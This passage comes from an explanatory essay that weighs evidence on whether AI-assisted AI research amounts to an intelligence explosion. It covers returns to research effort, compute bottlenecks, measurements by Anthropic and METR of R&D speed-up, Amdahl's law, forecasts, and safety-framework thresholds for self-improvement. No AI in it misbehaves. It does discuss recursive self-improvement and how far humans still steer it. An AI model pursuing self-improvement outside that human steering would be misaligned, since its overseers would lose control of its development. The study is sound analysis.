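The average for λ is suspiciously high, because it implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones assumed that extra researchers partly get in one another's way. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, each doubling would take about 82% as long as the last, so progress would still accelerate, but more slowly.

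Ho and Whitfill's estimate of *r* may also be too high. They measured research effort by counting the people who published papers, but computing power was growing rapidly throughout the period, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from better hardware. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make the true *r* higher.

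Cunningham and colleagues get a lower figure. They estimate that AI software becomes about three times as efficient each year while the effort going into it also triples, so the return is about 1. Their measure of effort includes computing power as well as people, so the return to extra researchers alone would be lower still. They also cite work by Forethought, another research organisation, which suggests that software progress would not keep accelerating without AI's own contribution to the research.

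Their calculation doesn't assume that AI has taken over all the research. They estimate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research effort by at least 15%. Since the first coding agents, each point has raised it by at most about 9%. They think this gain is increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

All these estimates measure efficiency, not the quality that Chiang was writing about. Ord points out that the model in which AI researchers multiply on fixed hardware describes a "labour explosion". It shows how a company might go from a thousand minds with an IQ of 300 to a million of them. It doesn't show that those minds could produce one with an IQ of 350, though they would presumably spend some of their time working on it.

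### Whether experiments need more computing power

The most important objection to the model is that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to work other than the final training of its products. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold, they would all have to share the same computers.

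Yudkowsky allowed for this in his reply to Chollet, who had claimed that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined researchers who think a thousand times as fast but have to run smaller experiments, and guessed that progress might be only 50 times as fast, which would still be an enormous acceleration.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the effect in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their basic model, extra researchers can easily make up for a shortage of computing power. In another version, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, adding researchers without adding chips achieves almost nothing. The data were too limited to show which version is right.

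More efficient software doesn't remove this bottleneck by itself. It reduces the compute needed for a given kind of experiment, but it also makes the largest possible training run more powerful. If a useful experiment has to use a fixed fraction of that run's compute, a company can do no more experiments than before. The problem mostly disappears if small experiments reliably predict results at large scale. Researchers can already make some predictions of this kind, and AI might learn to make better ones.

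Better algorithms may also need more hardware before they help. Cunningham and colleagues describe evidence that many past improvements bring large gains only in very large training runs. In an extreme version, a model's capability is *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *A* is the quality of its software and *T* is the computing power used to train it. With *T* fixed, better software helps only until *A* reaches *T*. However, researchers may have found mainly this kind of improvement because they expected more computing power every year, and might have found other kinds if they had not expected it.

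Training also takes time. The largest runs can last three months or more, so a new generation can't arrive every 16 days if each one needs a run like that. Ord shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time between generations shrinks towards zero. Very fast growth is still possible, because each generation could be much better than the last, and developers can also keep improving a model after its main training run.

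## Has AI-assisted AI research proved him wrong?

Chiang wrote that an intelligence explosion would probably never come. AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, which is at least the start of what Good described. For this to count against Chiang, AI has to do a large share of the research and make it go faster. Each generation of AI also has to speed up the research more than the last one did, or there is no explosion. Spreadsheets, for example, do much of an accountant's work and speed it up without producing better spreadsheets.

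### How much of the work AI does

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before Anthropic first released its coding agent in February 2025. The 80% is probably a slight underestimate, because some of the remaining code came from other automatic tools and the company's records have gaps.

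But writing code is only part of AI research. Three months later, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* used a broader measure and reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Leading means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them by type. Claude then studied how staff did each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role on Epoch AI's six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

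In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work. By August, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it, but did none of it fully autonomously. These figures deserve some caution, since Claude rated its own contribution and Anthropic sells Claude. They also don't show how important each task was, and a model could lead a quarter of a company's tasks but none of the most important ones.

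OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that by September the company had an "automated research intern", a goal it had announced the previous autumn. The term means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 26%, because it describes what the system can do rather than how much of OpenAI's research it does. Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) gives some idea of the amount. It quotes an OpenAI employee who says the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments that people ask for.

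Claude does best when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how much the original code could be improved, so this result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

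In a harder test, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Supervision was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Like the self-editing agents described earlier, these agents succeeded at a task with a clear score.

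Anthropic also tried to measure judgement by finding 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showing various models the work up to that point, and asking what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Suggestions from the best model of November 2025 were judged better 51% of the time, and those from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. This test favours the models because the researcher had chosen badly each time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. Claude's judgement is improving, but a research team would still be unwise to let it overrule a good researcher.

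### Whether the research goes faster

Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. In March, Anthropic polled 130 research staff. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

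Staff surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, its framing and its coarse questions. METR had earlier found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

METR later studied the speed of Anthropic's research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

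The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
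| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, though news reports often wrongly shortened its finding to "AI doubles Anthropic's pace". If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. One candidate is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability,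 apparently because of such models. People can therefore speed up progress by inventing a new method, even if AI does none of the research.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) points out that METR also gives no separate figures for individual stages of training. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

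Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. In August it told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put the figure just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. From one indicator in that document, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two estimates are not independent, because they draw on much of the same data. But Anthropic had access to all the evidence and little reason to exaggerate a figure that might trigger its own warning.

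### Why more code does not mean equally fast progress

At Anthropic, code output rose eightfold while the rate of progress only about doubled, and software companies in general show a similar gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Before a release, people still have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks.

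Computer scientists describe this kind of bottleneck with Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The table uses invented shares and assumes that AI makes its part of the work eight times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up | Limit, however fast AI becomes |
|---|---|---|
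| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.3 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 5.9 times | 20 times |
| 100% | 8 times | None from this law |

A team that automates half its work can at most double its speed, even if the automated half takes no time. Automating the last few per cent makes far more difference than automating the first few. So a company could report impressive figures for AI's share of the work for years without an intelligence explosion, and progress might then speed up suddenly when almost all the work is automated.

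Both companies have noticed such bottlenecks. Anthropic's staff now produce more code than people can comfortably review and more ideas than the company can pursue. OpenAI expects the overall pace of its research to rise less than its figures for code and experiments. But companies can also automate the work that causes a bottleneck. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and the company calculates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

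Research also doesn't always need the same mix of judgement and labour. A team with weak judgement but plenty of cheap labour can try many ideas instead of choosing one carefully. Anthropic argues that most AI progress already happens this way, because researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. But trying many ideas takes computing power, which may then become the bottleneck.

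### Whether the gains compound

METR's comparison covers only two periods, so it can't show whether the doubling in pace was a single jump or part of an acceleration that will continue. To show that the gains compound, researchers would need to measure how much each generation of models shortens the work on the next, and find that this effect grows enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of the research.

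The nearest thing to such a series is METR's measure of the length of software tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Anthropic reports that this length now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven before. That is an acceleration of about 1.75 times, but again it is a single change of pace. Anthropic's three example models don't show a steady acceleration. The length rose from four minutes in March 2024 to about an hour and a half a year later (a 22-fold rise), and to 12 hours a year after that (an eightfold rise).

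Better measurements may be hard to get. Models already score close to the maximum on many benchmarks, which hides any further improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

There is still little direct evidence of compounding. The AIDE² "ignition test" was inconclusive, and Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI's help with research was still growing too slowly to produce a self-sustaining acceleration. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest this could change soon.

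In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first released model to be rated "High" for self-improvement, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026). Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, a model counts as "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The framework reserves a higher level, "Critical", for fully automated AI research. One sign of that level would be several months in which OpenAI made each generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A "High" rating is therefore based on how useful AI is to researchers, and is little evidence of whether each improvement speeds up the next.

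### What forecasters expect

Forecasts have moved much further than the measurements. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, pushed its dates back during 2025. But by November 2026, its members expected AI to beat the best human experts between September 2027 and September 2028. Way Into AI reports that METR's finding was the main reason for the change, so the new dates aren't independent evidence for that finding. They show what the forecasters expect if the acceleration continues. OpenAI's plan to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 isn't a measurement either.

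One reason to take these dates seriously is that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But Anthropic lists several things that could slow progress after that. The trends may flatten, as many exponential trends do. Good research judgement may not come from more data and computing power, and may need a new kind of architecture. Chip factories and power grids may also grow too slowly. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, because every ability it can measure has kept improving so far.

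The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026 takes a more neutral position, and says that progress could slow down as well as speed up. *When AI Builds AI* reports on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, where experts disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. They also warned that new data might not settle the matter, because people with different assumptions about how AI research works would interpret it differently. For example, someone who thinks that judgement is the real bottleneck can accept METR's finding of a doubled pace and still expect it to level off.

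### Who is improving what

AISI reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a process that needs no human intervention. Nobody has built one. In some projects AI systems propose and test their own ideas, but people still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI describes its own research the same way, and adds that people decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

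ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some AI companies use the term more loosely, for any case in which AI helps to improve a model. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that programmers have already done this for years, using one generation of models to write code for the next. He thinks attempts to have models train new models have brought minor improvements but no great creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, believes companies are now much closer to such leaps.

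Thickstun's description fits Chiang's view that improvement happens across a civilisation. A programmer who uses Claude to write part of the next Claude is still one of many people building on shared tools. The bottlenecks also fit this view, since more code has brought much smaller gains wherever people still had to review it or decide what it was for. The experiment on supervising stronger models fits too, because people chose and defined the problem.

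The speed of the change fits Chiang's argument less well. Claude went from leading less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development to leading 26% in six months, and human workers have rarely handed over so much of a skilled job so quickly. An agent that designs its own experiments also does something that compilers and search engines never did. And if METR is right, one company has roughly doubled its rate of progress, mostly by adding AI labour, while the rest of civilisation changed much less. Chiang's comparison with ordinary tools gets weaker as people do less of the work themselves, though none of this is an intelligence explosion. AISI notes that the larger AI's share of the work becomes, the more each generation of models shapes the next.
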